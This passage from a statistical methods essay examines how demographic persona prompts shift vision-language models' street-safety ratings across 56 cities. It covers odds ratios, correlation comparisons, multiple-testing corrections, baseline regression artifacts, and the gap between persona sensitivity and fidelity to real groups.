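
The female persona raised LLaVA's unsafe rate by 7.1 points, from 5.5%, and Gemini's by 18.5 points, from 24.9%. LLaVA's rate therefore more than doubled, while Gemini's rose by about three quarters.

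Ratios of rates have a drawback of their own, because the result depends on which label one counts. The Unsafe rate grew by a larger factor in LLaVA, but the Safe rate fell by a larger factor in Gemini, from 75.1% to 56.7%, compared with a fall from 94.5% to 87.4% in LLaVA. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of an Unsafe label are the Unsafe rate divided by the Safe rate, and

odds ratio = odds under the persona ÷ odds under the neutral prompt.

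If Safe labels are counted instead, an odds ratio of 2 becomes one half, which is a change of the same size. The female persona's odds ratio is 3.8 in GPT-5.1, about 2.5 in LLaVA, about 2.3 in Gemini and 1.5 in Qwen. The shifts in LLaVA and Gemini are therefore nearly equal on this scale. LLaVA's shift is the smallest of the four in percentage points but the second largest by odds ratio.

Odds ratios suit a model whose cut-off for calling a street unsafe has moved. If the model's internal danger scores for the images follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, lowering the cut-off by a fixed amount multiplies the odds by the same factor at any starting rate. With a factor of 2.5, the changes in percentage points differ widely:

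| Starting rate | New rate | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | +6.6 |
| 50% | 71.4% | +21.4 |
| 90% | 95.7% | +5.7 |

The same table applies to cities within one model. If scores shift by 21 points in one city and 7 in another, an analyst might conclude that the persona reacts more strongly to the first city's streets, when the model has only become more cautious everywhere.

The difference between 2.5 and 2.3 is too small to interpret. If the danger scores followed an exact bell curve, the female persona would have moved the cut-off by 0.45 standard deviations in LLaVA and 0.51 in Gemini, which reverses the order. We can conclude from the rates that the two shifts are similar in size, but not which is larger.

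Odds ratios also become unstable near 0% or 100%. LLaVA 13B labelled 39.2% of images Unsafe under the neutral prompt, 94.2% when answering as a Black/African American person and 99.1% when answering as a Native American person. The increases are 55.0 and 59.9 points, out of a possible 60.8, but the odds ratios are about 25 and 171. The second ratio depends on the 0.9% of images still labelled Safe, or roughly 14 of 1,530. If half of those had also been labelled Unsafe, the ratio would have doubled. At such a rate, it is best to report that the model labels nearly every image Unsafe. Its ranking of cities under that persona would also depend on a few labels.

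Two different calculations are called odds ratios, so a report should state which one it uses. Suppose that out of 100 images, 20 are Unsafe under the neutral prompt and 35 under a persona, because 16 changed to Unsafe and one changed back. Dividing the overall odds of Unsafe under the persona by the odds under the neutral prompt gives 2.2. Some methods for paired data instead divide the number of changes to Unsafe by the number of changes back, which gives 16.

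The paired effect size d_z can produce yet another order, as three of the published shifts show.

| Model and persona | Neutral | Persona | Δ | Odds ratio | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, young | 5.5% | 21.6% | +16.1 | 4.7 | 1.22 |
| Gemini, young | 24.9% | 43.1% | +18.3 | 2.3 | 1.88 |
| Qwen, elderly | 22.7% | 33.7% | +11.0 | 1.7 | 1.70 |

Gemini has the largest shift in points, and LLaVA has the largest odds ratio. Qwen has the smallest shift on both scales, but its d_z is higher than LLaVA's because its shift varies less across cities. The standard deviation of the city differences is 6.4 points for Qwen and 13.2 for LLaVA.

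The best scale depends on the purpose. A planner who must inspect every street labelled Unsafe needs percentage points, since each extra point means more streets to inspect. A researcher who wants to know which model reacts more strongly to a persona should look at odds ratios too. Publishing both the starting and final rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### Correlations that share the neutral ranking

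Gemini's neutral ranking has a ρ of 0.92 with its ranking under the female persona and 0.84 with its ranking under the elderly persona. These two correlations aren't independent, because both use the same neutral ranking and the same cities. If a city's neutral rate is unusually high by chance, that affects both correlations. It is therefore a mistake to test whether they differ with the standard formula for two independent correlations, which gives p = 0.06.

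Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, present free software for comparing two correlations. It distinguishes three cases:

- The correlations come from separate groups, such as two sets of cities.
- They come from the same group and share a variable, as when two personas are each compared with neutral.
- They come from the same group but share no variable. One example is the male persona's ρ in Gemini and in Qwen, which involves four rankings of the same cities.

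For the case with a shared variable, García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten published tests. Five gave false positives at the wrong rate even with normally distributed data. Of the other five, García-Pérez prefers the Williams test. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two personas' correlations with neutral, ρ₁₂ is their correlation with each other, and m is the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, then

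t = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) × √{(n − 3)(1 + ρ₁₂) ÷ [2R + m²(1 − ρ₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)]},

where R = 1 − ρ₁² − ρ₂² − ρ₁₂² + 2ρ₁ρ₂ρ₁₂. The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

García-Pérez notes that papers rarely report ρ₁₂, and the street-view study doesn't either. The other two correlations still limit its value, because two rankings that both closely resemble the neutral one must resemble each other to some extent. With correlations of 0.92 and 0.84, ρ₁₂ must lie between 0.56 and 0.99. Across that range, the Williams test gives a t of at least 2.40 for 56 cities, so p is at most about 0.02. The Williams test therefore detects a difference that the test for independent correlations missed.

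But that p-value is probably too low. Applying the test to Spearman's ρ means using ranks as the data, and ranks are spread evenly instead of following a bell curve. In García-Pérez's simulations with evenly spread data, the Williams test produced more false positives the further the correlations were from zero, and here they are close to 1. The evidence is stronger for the Native American and elderly personas, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.84. For these, t is at least 3.46 whatever the value of ρ₁₂, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

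If the city rates are available, a paired bootstrap is a good alternative. It resamples whole cities, as for the average Δ, but keeps each city's rates under all three prompts together. In every resample, it calculates the difference between the two personas' correlations with neutral. If the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero, the personas differ in how much they change the ranking. The same procedure can compare two models if each draw keeps a city's rates from both. If the list of cities is fixed, the analyst can resample the images within each city instead.

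The lopsided error around high correlations also affects bootstrap intervals. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), which compares two rankings of 12 AI models, the interval ends at the observed ρ of 0.92. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance* (Cornella-Barba, Gunn and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 stroke patients, uses a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skew. It also applies the Williams test to ranks, so it is a useful template for comparing personas.

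### Significant in one model but not in another

The male persona raised Gemini's unsafe rate by 1.83 points (p = 0.015) and Qwen's by 0.93 points (p = 0.210). The shifts differ by only 0.9 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.7. If they were independent, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.4. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from these results that the word "male" affects Gemini but not Qwen.

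The two models' shifts aren't independent, since both models judged the same images, so the correct test is again a paired one. It subtracts Qwen's Δ from Gemini's in each city and applies the sign-flip test to the 56 results. The difference of 0.9 points would be significant only if the two models' shifts had a correlation above about 0.8 across cities.

It is a mistake to conclude that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe this error as very common. García-Pérez gives the example of a study that correlated the grades of 73 programming students with the ratio between the lengths of two fingers. The correlation was significant for the right hand (−0.22) but not for the left (−0.13), yet the difference between the hands was not significant (Williams test, p =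 0.46).

P-values can differ widely for similar shifts. The White/Caucasian persona raised LLaVA's rate by 1.32 points with p = 0.006, and the Middle Eastern/North African persona raised GPT-5.1's by 1.04 points with p = 0.163. GPT-5.1's differences varied more across cities, so its shift was harder to distinguish from zero.

Beneduce and colleagues avoid the error in their main comparisons by directly testing female against male personas and elderly against young ones. In Gemini, the elderly and young personas each differ significantly from neutral but not from each other (p = 0.87).

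A non-significant result doesn't show that a persona has no effect. Qwen's interval for the male persona runs from −0.51 to +2.35 points, so it is compatible with no shift but also with a shift of two points. If the analyst had decided beforehand that anything under three points was too small to matter, the interval would support the claim that the effect is negligible, which is more useful than "not significant". However, the interval reflects only differences between cities, not between wordings of the prompt.

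Testing whether ρ differs from zero is almost useless, because a significant result shows only that two rankings have something in common, which nobody doubted. With 56 cities, any ρ above about 0.26 is significant at the usual threshold. LLaVA's lowest value, 0.54, is well above that, but a ranking in which a typical city moves by more than 15 places is hardly stable.

### Counting significant results among many tests

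Beneduce and colleagues compared personas of six races and ethnicities with the neutral baseline in four models, and 19 of the 24 tests had a p-value below 0.05. If no persona had any effect, we would expect about one p-value that low, so chance can't explain most of the results. It could explain a few of the weaker ones, and the researchers state that they did not adjust the p-values for the number of tests.

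The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 24 tests, p has to be below 0.05 ÷ 24 = 0.0021. This keeps the chance of any false positives to at most 5%. Fifteen of the results pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ 24. The last p-value below its limit and all those before it count as significant.

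| Result | p | Position | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 strongest results | below 0.001 | 1–15 | 0.002–0.031 | Yes | Yes |
| LLaVA, White/Caucasian | 0.006 | 16 | 0.033 | No | Yes |
| Gemini, Black/African American | 0.007 | 17 | 0.035 | No | Yes |
| Gemini, White/Caucasian | 0.042 | 18 | 0.038 | No | No |
| GPT-5.1, White/Caucasian | 0.044 | 19 | 0.040 | No | No |

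Neither correction affects the large shifts. The claim that the White/Caucasian persona differs significantly from neutral in three models is much weaker, because only one of the three results remains significant under the milder correction and none does under the stricter one.

The outcome also depends on which tests are grouped into one family for correction. Including the 20 gender and age tests brings the total to 44 and raises the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for Gemini's White/Caucasian result to 0.042, almost exactly its p-value. An analyst who chose the family after seeing this could choose whether the result counts as significant. Cornella-Barba and colleagues defined separate families for their correlations and for the comparisons between them, and adjusted the p-values within each family.

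Statisticians disagree about when a correction is necessary. García-Pérez argues that researchers don't need to adjust the threshold when each test supports its own separate claim. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider uncorrected results from a large exploratory search unacceptable without a clear justification. For the personas, the need for a correction depends on how the result came to be reported. A researcher who planned to study only GPT-5.1's female persona can use the ordinary threshold, but one who tested 24 combinations and reported only the significant ones should correct for all 24.

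The same applies to correlations. Eleven personas form 55 pairs per model, so picking the most striking pair amounts to running 55 tests, for which the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0009. I compared the Native American and elderly personas in Gemini above only because their correlations looked so different, and that comparison would narrowly miss the threshold if t were at its minimum of 3.46.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove an error that the tests share. All six comparisons in a model use the same neutral rates, so if those rates are a point too low by chance, all six shifts come out a point too high. The number of random sign patterns also limits how small a p-value can be. With 10,000 patterns, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so no result could pass a Bonferroni correction for more than 500 tests.

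### Relating the change to the starting level

After finding an average shift, an analyst may want to know whether the persona has more effect in cities that looked safe under the neutral prompt. Correlating each city's Δ with its neutral rate is a flawed way to test this, because chance errors in the neutral rate enter both variables with opposite signs.

In this invented example, the persona raises the true rate by exactly 10 points in every city. Each measured rate is 6 points too high or too low.

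| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True neutral rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Measured, neutral | 31% | 31% | 19% | 19% | 41% | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Measured, persona | 41% | 29% | 41% | 29% | 51% | 39% | 51% | 39% |
| Measured Δ | +10 | −2 | +22 | +10 | +10 | −2 | +22 | +10 |

The average Δ of 10 points is correct. But Δ has a correlation of −0.54 with the measured neutral rate, and the fitted slope is −0.59, as if a city that starts 10 points higher rose by 6 points less. Splitting the cities into halves by measured neutral rate doesn't remove this pattern, because the four with the lowest rates seem to rise by 16 points on average and the other four by only 4.

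Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrate the same effect for studies of brain stimulation. They generated unrelated random scores for 50 imaginary people before and after a treatment that did nothing. The change correlated at −0.67 with the starting score, close to the −0.71 expected in theory. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes medical trials in which this error made blood pressure drugs seem more potent in patients with very high blood pressure, a pattern that disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

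If k is the share of the variance in the neutral rates that comes from error, the observed slope is

observed slope = true slope × (1 − k) − k.

In the example, the true slope is zero and k is 0.59, which gives the slope of −0.59. Only errors that the two prompts don't share count toward k. For GPT-5.1, the choice of photographs accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the neutral rates. If the persona prompt had been used with a new set of photographs, this variance would produce a false slope of about −0.25. Because both prompts used the same photographs, much of this error cancels and the false slope should be smaller.

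A negative correlation can also arise without any measurement error. *Recovery after stroke* gives a general formula for the correlation between a starting value and the change from it. With s₁ and s₂ as the standard deviations of the neutral and persona rates and r as their correlation,

correlation of Δ with the neutral rate = (r × s₂ − s₁) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂).

For r = 0.94, the correlation between Δ and the neutral rate is −0.17 if the two sets of rates are equally spread out, −0.95 if the persona halves the spread and +0.30 if it widens the spread by a fifth. LLaVA 13B's Native American persona is an extreme case. It labels 99.1% of images Unsafe, so nearly every city ends up close to 100% and each city's Δ is about 100 minus its neutral rate. The correlation must then be close to −1, but only because of the ceiling, so it isn't evidence of how the persona responds to different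 kinds of street.

Plotting Δ against the mean of the two rates, as Bland and Altman recommend, removes the false slope if both prompts have equally large errors. In the example with eight cities, the correlation becomes exactly zero. But if the persona's answers are noisier than the neutral ones, the plot will show a false upward trend.

Another solution is to use a second neutral run. The analyst can plot the rate from the first run on the horizontal axis and calculate Δ from the second, so that the random error of one run no longer affects both variables. Makin and Orban de Xivry similarly recommend using one part of the data to form subgroups and another to compare them. Beneduce and colleagues already have the runs for this. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would then show whether any remaining slope comes from the limits at 0% and 100%.

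### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Did the persona change the average level? | Δ in percentage points, with both rates and an interval |
| Did it change the order of the cities? | ρ, with the largest shift in rank |
| Did it move all cities by a similar amount? | Standard deviation of the city differences |
| Which model's level reacts more strongly? | Odds ratios, with the starting rates |
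| Which model's ranking is more sensitive? | ρ compared with the ρ between two neutral runs, with the spread of the city rates |
| Do two personas change the ranking to different degrees? | Paired bootstrap interval for the difference between their correlations |
| Does a persona shift one model more than another? | Paired test of the two models' Δ in each city |
| Which of many shifts are unlikely to be chance? | P-values corrected within a family of tests chosen in advance |
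| Does the shift depend on the starting level? | Δ from one neutral run plotted against the rate from another |

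## Whether a stable ranking is an accurate one

A model could rank cities by how many of their photographs show trees, regardless of the prompt. Every paraphrase and persona would then give the same order, and ρ would always be 1, but the ranking would measure greenery instead of how safe the streets look. The statistics so far can't reveal this mistake because they only compare the model's outputs with each other. To find it, a researcher needs people's judgements of the same streets.

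High stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Qwen's rankings under the eleven personas have an average correlation of 0.94 with its neutral ranking, while its unsafe rates under the neutral prompt have a correlation of 0.71 with the rates in the crowd's labels. If both figures were ordinary correlations between the same kind of rates, a typical persona's correlation with the crowd could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91.

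### Correlation and slope

Beneduce and colleagues compared each city's unsafe rate under the neutral prompt with the share of its images labelled Unsafe based on Place Pulse votes. They fitted a straight line through the 56 cities, giving more weight to cities with more images.

| Model | Images labelled Unsafe | Correlation with the crowd | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
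| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Crowd labels | 51.0% | – | – |

The correlation measures how closely the cities follow the line. The slope is how many points the model's rate rises for each one-point rise in the crowd's rate. Two invented models show why both matter.

| | A | B | C | D | Correlation | Slope |
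|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | – | – |
| Compressed model | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Scattered model | 40% | 20% | 40% | 100% | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The compressed model puts the cities in the right order. But a government that used its estimates and acted wherever the rate exceeded 30% would do nothing, although the crowd's rate is above 30% in three cities. The scattered model has a slope of 1 and the same average as the crowd, yet a government that relied on it would go to A instead of B.

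The four real models have both faults to some degree. With 56 cities, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.75 for LLaVA and from 0.55 to 0.82 for Qwen. These intervals overlap, so the table doesn't establish which model orders the cities best.

Beneduce and colleagues' main measure of accuracy, the F1 score for the Safe label, is less informative. F1 is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's Safe labels that match the crowd's, and recall R is the share of the crowd's Safe images that the model also labels Safe. The four models score between 65% and 69%. A model that labelled every image Safe would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the city's share of Safe images, s, so its F1 would be 2s ÷ (1 + s). This averages about 63% over the published shares for the 56 cities. Such a model would be useless because it couldn't distinguish between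 images, but it would give the same labels under every prompt.

The F1 scores are 22 to 29 points lower in the Global South, which may reflect a smaller share of Safe images rather than less accurate models. The crowd rated southern cities as less safe, and a model that labels every image Safe has an F1 score of 2s ÷ (1 + s), which falls with the share of Safe images, s. The share of images that all four models got wrong was nearly the same in both regions, at 24.2% in the North and 24.4% in the South.

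### Where the models draw the line

Beneduce and colleagues conclude that the models systematically under-report unsafe scenes, and the errors are certainly one-sided. All four models agreed on the label Safe for about 1,055 images, and the crowd's labels differed for about 370 of them. All four agreed on Unsafe for roughly 85 images, and the crowd's labels differed for fewer than two. Agreement between models therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

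However, the volunteers never called a street unsafe, and the crowd's 51% comes from splitting their scores at the median. If the researchers had labelled only the lowest quarter Unsafe, the crowd's rate would have been 25%, almost the same as Gemini's. So the models apply the word "unsafe" to worse streets than the median split does. Nearly all the errors that the four models share are on images that scored just below the median, which fits this explanation.

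A stricter cut-off also flattens the slope. Suppose the scores of the streets in two cities follow bell curves of equal width, with averages one standard deviation apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages gives unsafe rates of 31% and 69%, about as far from the mean as the rates of typical cities in the study. Moving the cut-off down by one standard deviation gives 7% and 31%. The average is then 19%, like GPT-5.1's, and the gap between the cities shrinks from 38 points to 24. The slope is 0.63, even though every street still has the score the crowd gave it.

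The same calculation with the other models' unsafe rates gives slopes of 0.76 for Gemini, 0.72 for Qwen and 0.23 for LLaVA. These are rough estimates because real cities don't fit two bell curves exactly, but they suggest that much of the compression between cities results from the low unsafe rates rather than a separate fault.

This also makes it risky to "correct" a model with a persona. When prompted to answer as a female person, GPT-5.1 labels 46.5% of images Unsafe, much closer to the crowd's 51% than the 18.7% it gives under the neutral prompt. But the persona could just be lowering the threshold for calling a street unsafe, so the closer match isn't evidence that the model has learned how women see the streets or that it now ranks the cities more accurately.

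### How error in the labels affects the slope

Beneduce and colleagues add a caution that applies to any fitted line. If the crowd's rates contain random error, some cities will lie too far right or left on the plot for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. This stretches the points horizontally and flattens the line. Statisticians call it regression dilution:

observed slope = true slope × share of the variance in the crowd's rates that is not error.

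If error made up a fifth of that variance, GPT-5.1's slope of 0.53 would correspond to a true slope of 0.66. For the true slope to be 1, error would have to make up 47% of the variance for GPT-5.1 and 77% for LLaVA. Since both models are compared with the same labels, no single amount of error can explain both slopes. The small number of images per city matters less here than for the ranking, because the model and the crowd judged the same images.

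The formula assumes that errors only add to or subtract from the true rate, but wrong Safe and Unsafe labels can also pull the measured rate toward 50%. If one label in ten is wrong in each direction, a true rate of 80% becomes 74% and a true rate of 20% becomes 26%. This narrows the crowd's range and makes the fitted line steeper. Label error could therefore bias these slopes either way, though it would normally lower the correlation.

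### Comparing individual scenes with human judgements

Zhao and colleagues compared the three language models with human perception one image at a time. Their human reference was an existing image model that other researchers had trained on large numbers of pairwise human choices. This reference model scored the same 3,000 street views as the language models, which used the neutral prompt.

The rank correlation was highest for beauty, at 0.59 to 0.64 depending on the language model, followed by wealth at 0.50 to 0.54. It was lower for safety and lowest of the six qualities for boredom, at 0.28 to 0.33. A map of beauty would therefore be more trustworthy than a map of boredom, even if both were equally stable across prompts.

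These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.60 to 0.71 for the 56 cities, because averaging over a city's images cancels some of the errors on individual images and so tends to raise city-level correlations. The reference also has errors, since it is itself a prediction of what people would choose. Where the reference and a language model disagree, the model might occasionally be closer to what people think.

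Human descriptions of 1,000 images from Britain and Ireland were less positive than the models' descriptions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human texts had an average sentiment of 0.39, while the models' texts ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The human texts also varied more, with an average distance of 0.73 from the centre of the group, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for the models under the neutral prompt. Some of that difference in variation is expected, because many people wrote the human texts, while each model followed one instruction to write a single paragraph of 55 to 75 words.

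### What "flattened" means

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce differences between groups of people. They used human data from Quintana and colleagues to build pairs of street scenes, with 90 candidate pairs each for gender, age and country. For each pair, a group in the data prefers the left scene, the right scene or neither. Zhao and colleagues determined each model's choice by comparing the scores it gave the two scenes.

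Each result falls into one of four classes:

- **Aligned:** the model's choice matches the human choice for every group.
- **Reversed:** the model's choice is the opposite of the human choice for every group.
- **Flattened:** the model makes the same choice for all groups, although the human groups differ.
- **Mixed:** everything else.

Suppose women see the left street as safer and men see the right one as safer. A model that chooses left for both has flattened the difference, even though it is right about women. Across all pairs and models, 81.7% of results were flattened, 2.2% were aligned, 2.2% were reversed and about 14% were mixed. When the models separated the groups completely, they were no more likely to get the direction right than wrong.

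Two features of the test make the result less decisive. "Aligned" is a strict standard, especially for comparisons with many countries, because a single wrong group means failure. The prompts that Zhao and colleagues print also name regions and nations but not genders or ages, so it is unclear how the models were told which gender or age to adopt. If they weren't told, they could not have avoided flattening on those pairs.

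The definition also changes how to interpret a high ρ between personas. If a female persona lowers every safety score by ten points, the choice in every pair stays the same, so the result counts as flattened despite the change in level. Similarly, Beneduce and colleagues found large shifts in level while the order of cities stayed largely unchanged. An analyst who wants one robust ranking would welcome that stability, but if women and men actually rank the cities differently, it means the model has missed the difference.

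### How far people agree with each other

A model can't match human judgements perfectly if the people disagree. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) measured how well people agreed with each other and how well models agreed with them on the same images. Twelve people from seven community organisations in Montreal answered 30 questions about 100 street scenes, half photographs and half realistic synthetic images. The questions ranged from whether there was seating to their overall impression, and seven vision-language models answered the same ones.

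The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet, where 1 means full agreement with the human consensus. For agreement between people, Mushkani used Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

α is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than random answers would. People agreed most about seating, economic activity and how many people were present. The models tended to score higher on questions where α was higher, and most of them did better on visible features than on subjective ones.

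The exceptions help to distinguish poor model performance from a vague question. People agreed well about economic activity, but the models' scores were only middling, which suggests the models missed something visible. For the overall impression, people most often chose "accessible" or "comfortable", while several models overused "not applicable". The models were instructed to give that answer when the evidence was unclear, so part of this mismatch comes from the prompt.

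Human disagreement limits how well a model can score. If 70% of people would call a street unsafe, the best single answer is Unsafe, but a label from one randomly chosen person would contradict it 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three people would contradict it 22% of the time. The Montreal images had between one and three human answers each, so even a perfect model would have lost points on contested questions. The link between α and the models' scores doesn't by itself prove that disagreement lowered the scores, because features that are hard to see in a photograph could lower both.

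Mushkani's (2026) position paper *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, which uses the same data, argues that studies should report human agreement and the rate of "cannot judge" answers next to every model score. It also argues that affected communities should be able to contest the categories before anyone uses the results to justify decisions about a city.

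Mushkani rejects the objection that disagreement is just noise that a majority vote removes, because agreement varies too much between questions for a majority label to mean the same thing each time. If benchmarks were limited to visible features, as another objection proposes, planners would still use models to judge comfort and safety, but without any evidence of how those judgements compare with people's.

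Collecting more votes per image, as the street-view study did with its minimum of 22, reduces the error in the crowd's average, but it can't resolve a lasting disagreement between groups. If older people consistently dislike a street that younger people find pleasant, a thousand votes will give a precise average that may describe neither group.

### Sensitivity to a persona and fidelity to a group

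A model is sensitive to a persona if naming that persona in the prompt changes its answers, and faithful if the change brings its answers closer to those of the people described. The experiment on 56 cities measured only sensitivity, because Place Pulse has no separate labels from women, elderly people or any other group for these images. Beneduce and colleagues say their results establish "persona sensitivity, not demographic fidelity".

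Their data show that the models can't all be faithful. The gap between the female and male personas ranged from 4 points in LLaVA to 22 in GPT-5.1, so at least one of these two models must be nine or more points away from the real difference between women and men. The gap has the same sign in all four models and agrees with human studies, which report that women are more sensitive to isolation and poor lighting, though a crude stereotype would also produce that sign.

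da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, tested whether personas add anything reproducible or useful. They combined two genders, two income levels, two political orientations and three personality types into 24 personas. Qwen3-VL-8B rated 50 urban images from negative to positive on a five-point scale, 50 times for each persona.

For a typical persona and image, 98% of the repetitions gave the same rating. The temperature was only 0.1 and the random seed was fixed, however, so this mostly shows that the same input gives the same output. Differences between personas were real but accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Gender had no effect here, with male and female personas both averaging −0.18, although it had some of the largest effects in the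 street-view study. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so a persona effect found in one setting shouldn't be assumed in another.

The researchers then compared the most common rating for each image with the ratings of human workers, both for all the personas together and for the same model without a persona. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes, with the model's reasoning switched on in both conditions.

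| Task | With personas | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or not | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Positive or not | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Three classes | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Five classes | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The model scored higher on every task without a persona, when it gave five answers per image, than with personas, when it gave almost 1,200. With personas, 78% of the ratings were at one of the two extremes, compared with about 65% without a persona and 35% among people. The test used at most 50 images, and the 95% margins for the persona scores are around 0.1, as large as most of the differences. The test therefore doesn't firmly show that personas reduce accuracy, but it gives no sign that they improve it.

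Agreement with the human ratings also doesn't measure how faithfully a persona represents the people it describes, because the ratings came from workers in general, not from people matching each persona. A persona that faithfully represented someone on a low income might score lower because it disagreed with the general majority.

In their later study with two models, da Silva and colleagues found that personas changed how the models justified a rating much more than how they described the scene. Descriptions written under different personas were only 2% to 4% less similar than those written under the same persona, while justifications were 15% to 30% less similar. A convincing explanation in an elderly person's voice is therefore weak evidence that the persona changed how the model processed the street scene.

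Beneduce and colleagues defend personas as "diagnostic interventions" that show how an answer changes when the prompt names an observer. They warn against treating personas as survey respondents or as substitutes for the groups described. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a model can write fluently in a regional voice without reproducing the experience or the disagreements of people who live there. Researchers can use the same prompts to diagnose a model or to stand in for people, but they don't need to make claims about real people when they use them only for diagnosis.

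To test fidelity, a researcher would have women and men judge the same images as the model. If the personas are faithful, the female persona's ranking should match the women's ranking better than the male persona's does, and better than it matches the men's. If everyone answers the same question with the same two labels, the gap in unsafe rates between the personas should also be about as large as the gap between women and men. Both comparisons need the reliability of each group's ranking as a reference, because even the rankings from two random halves of the women wouldn't agree perfectly.
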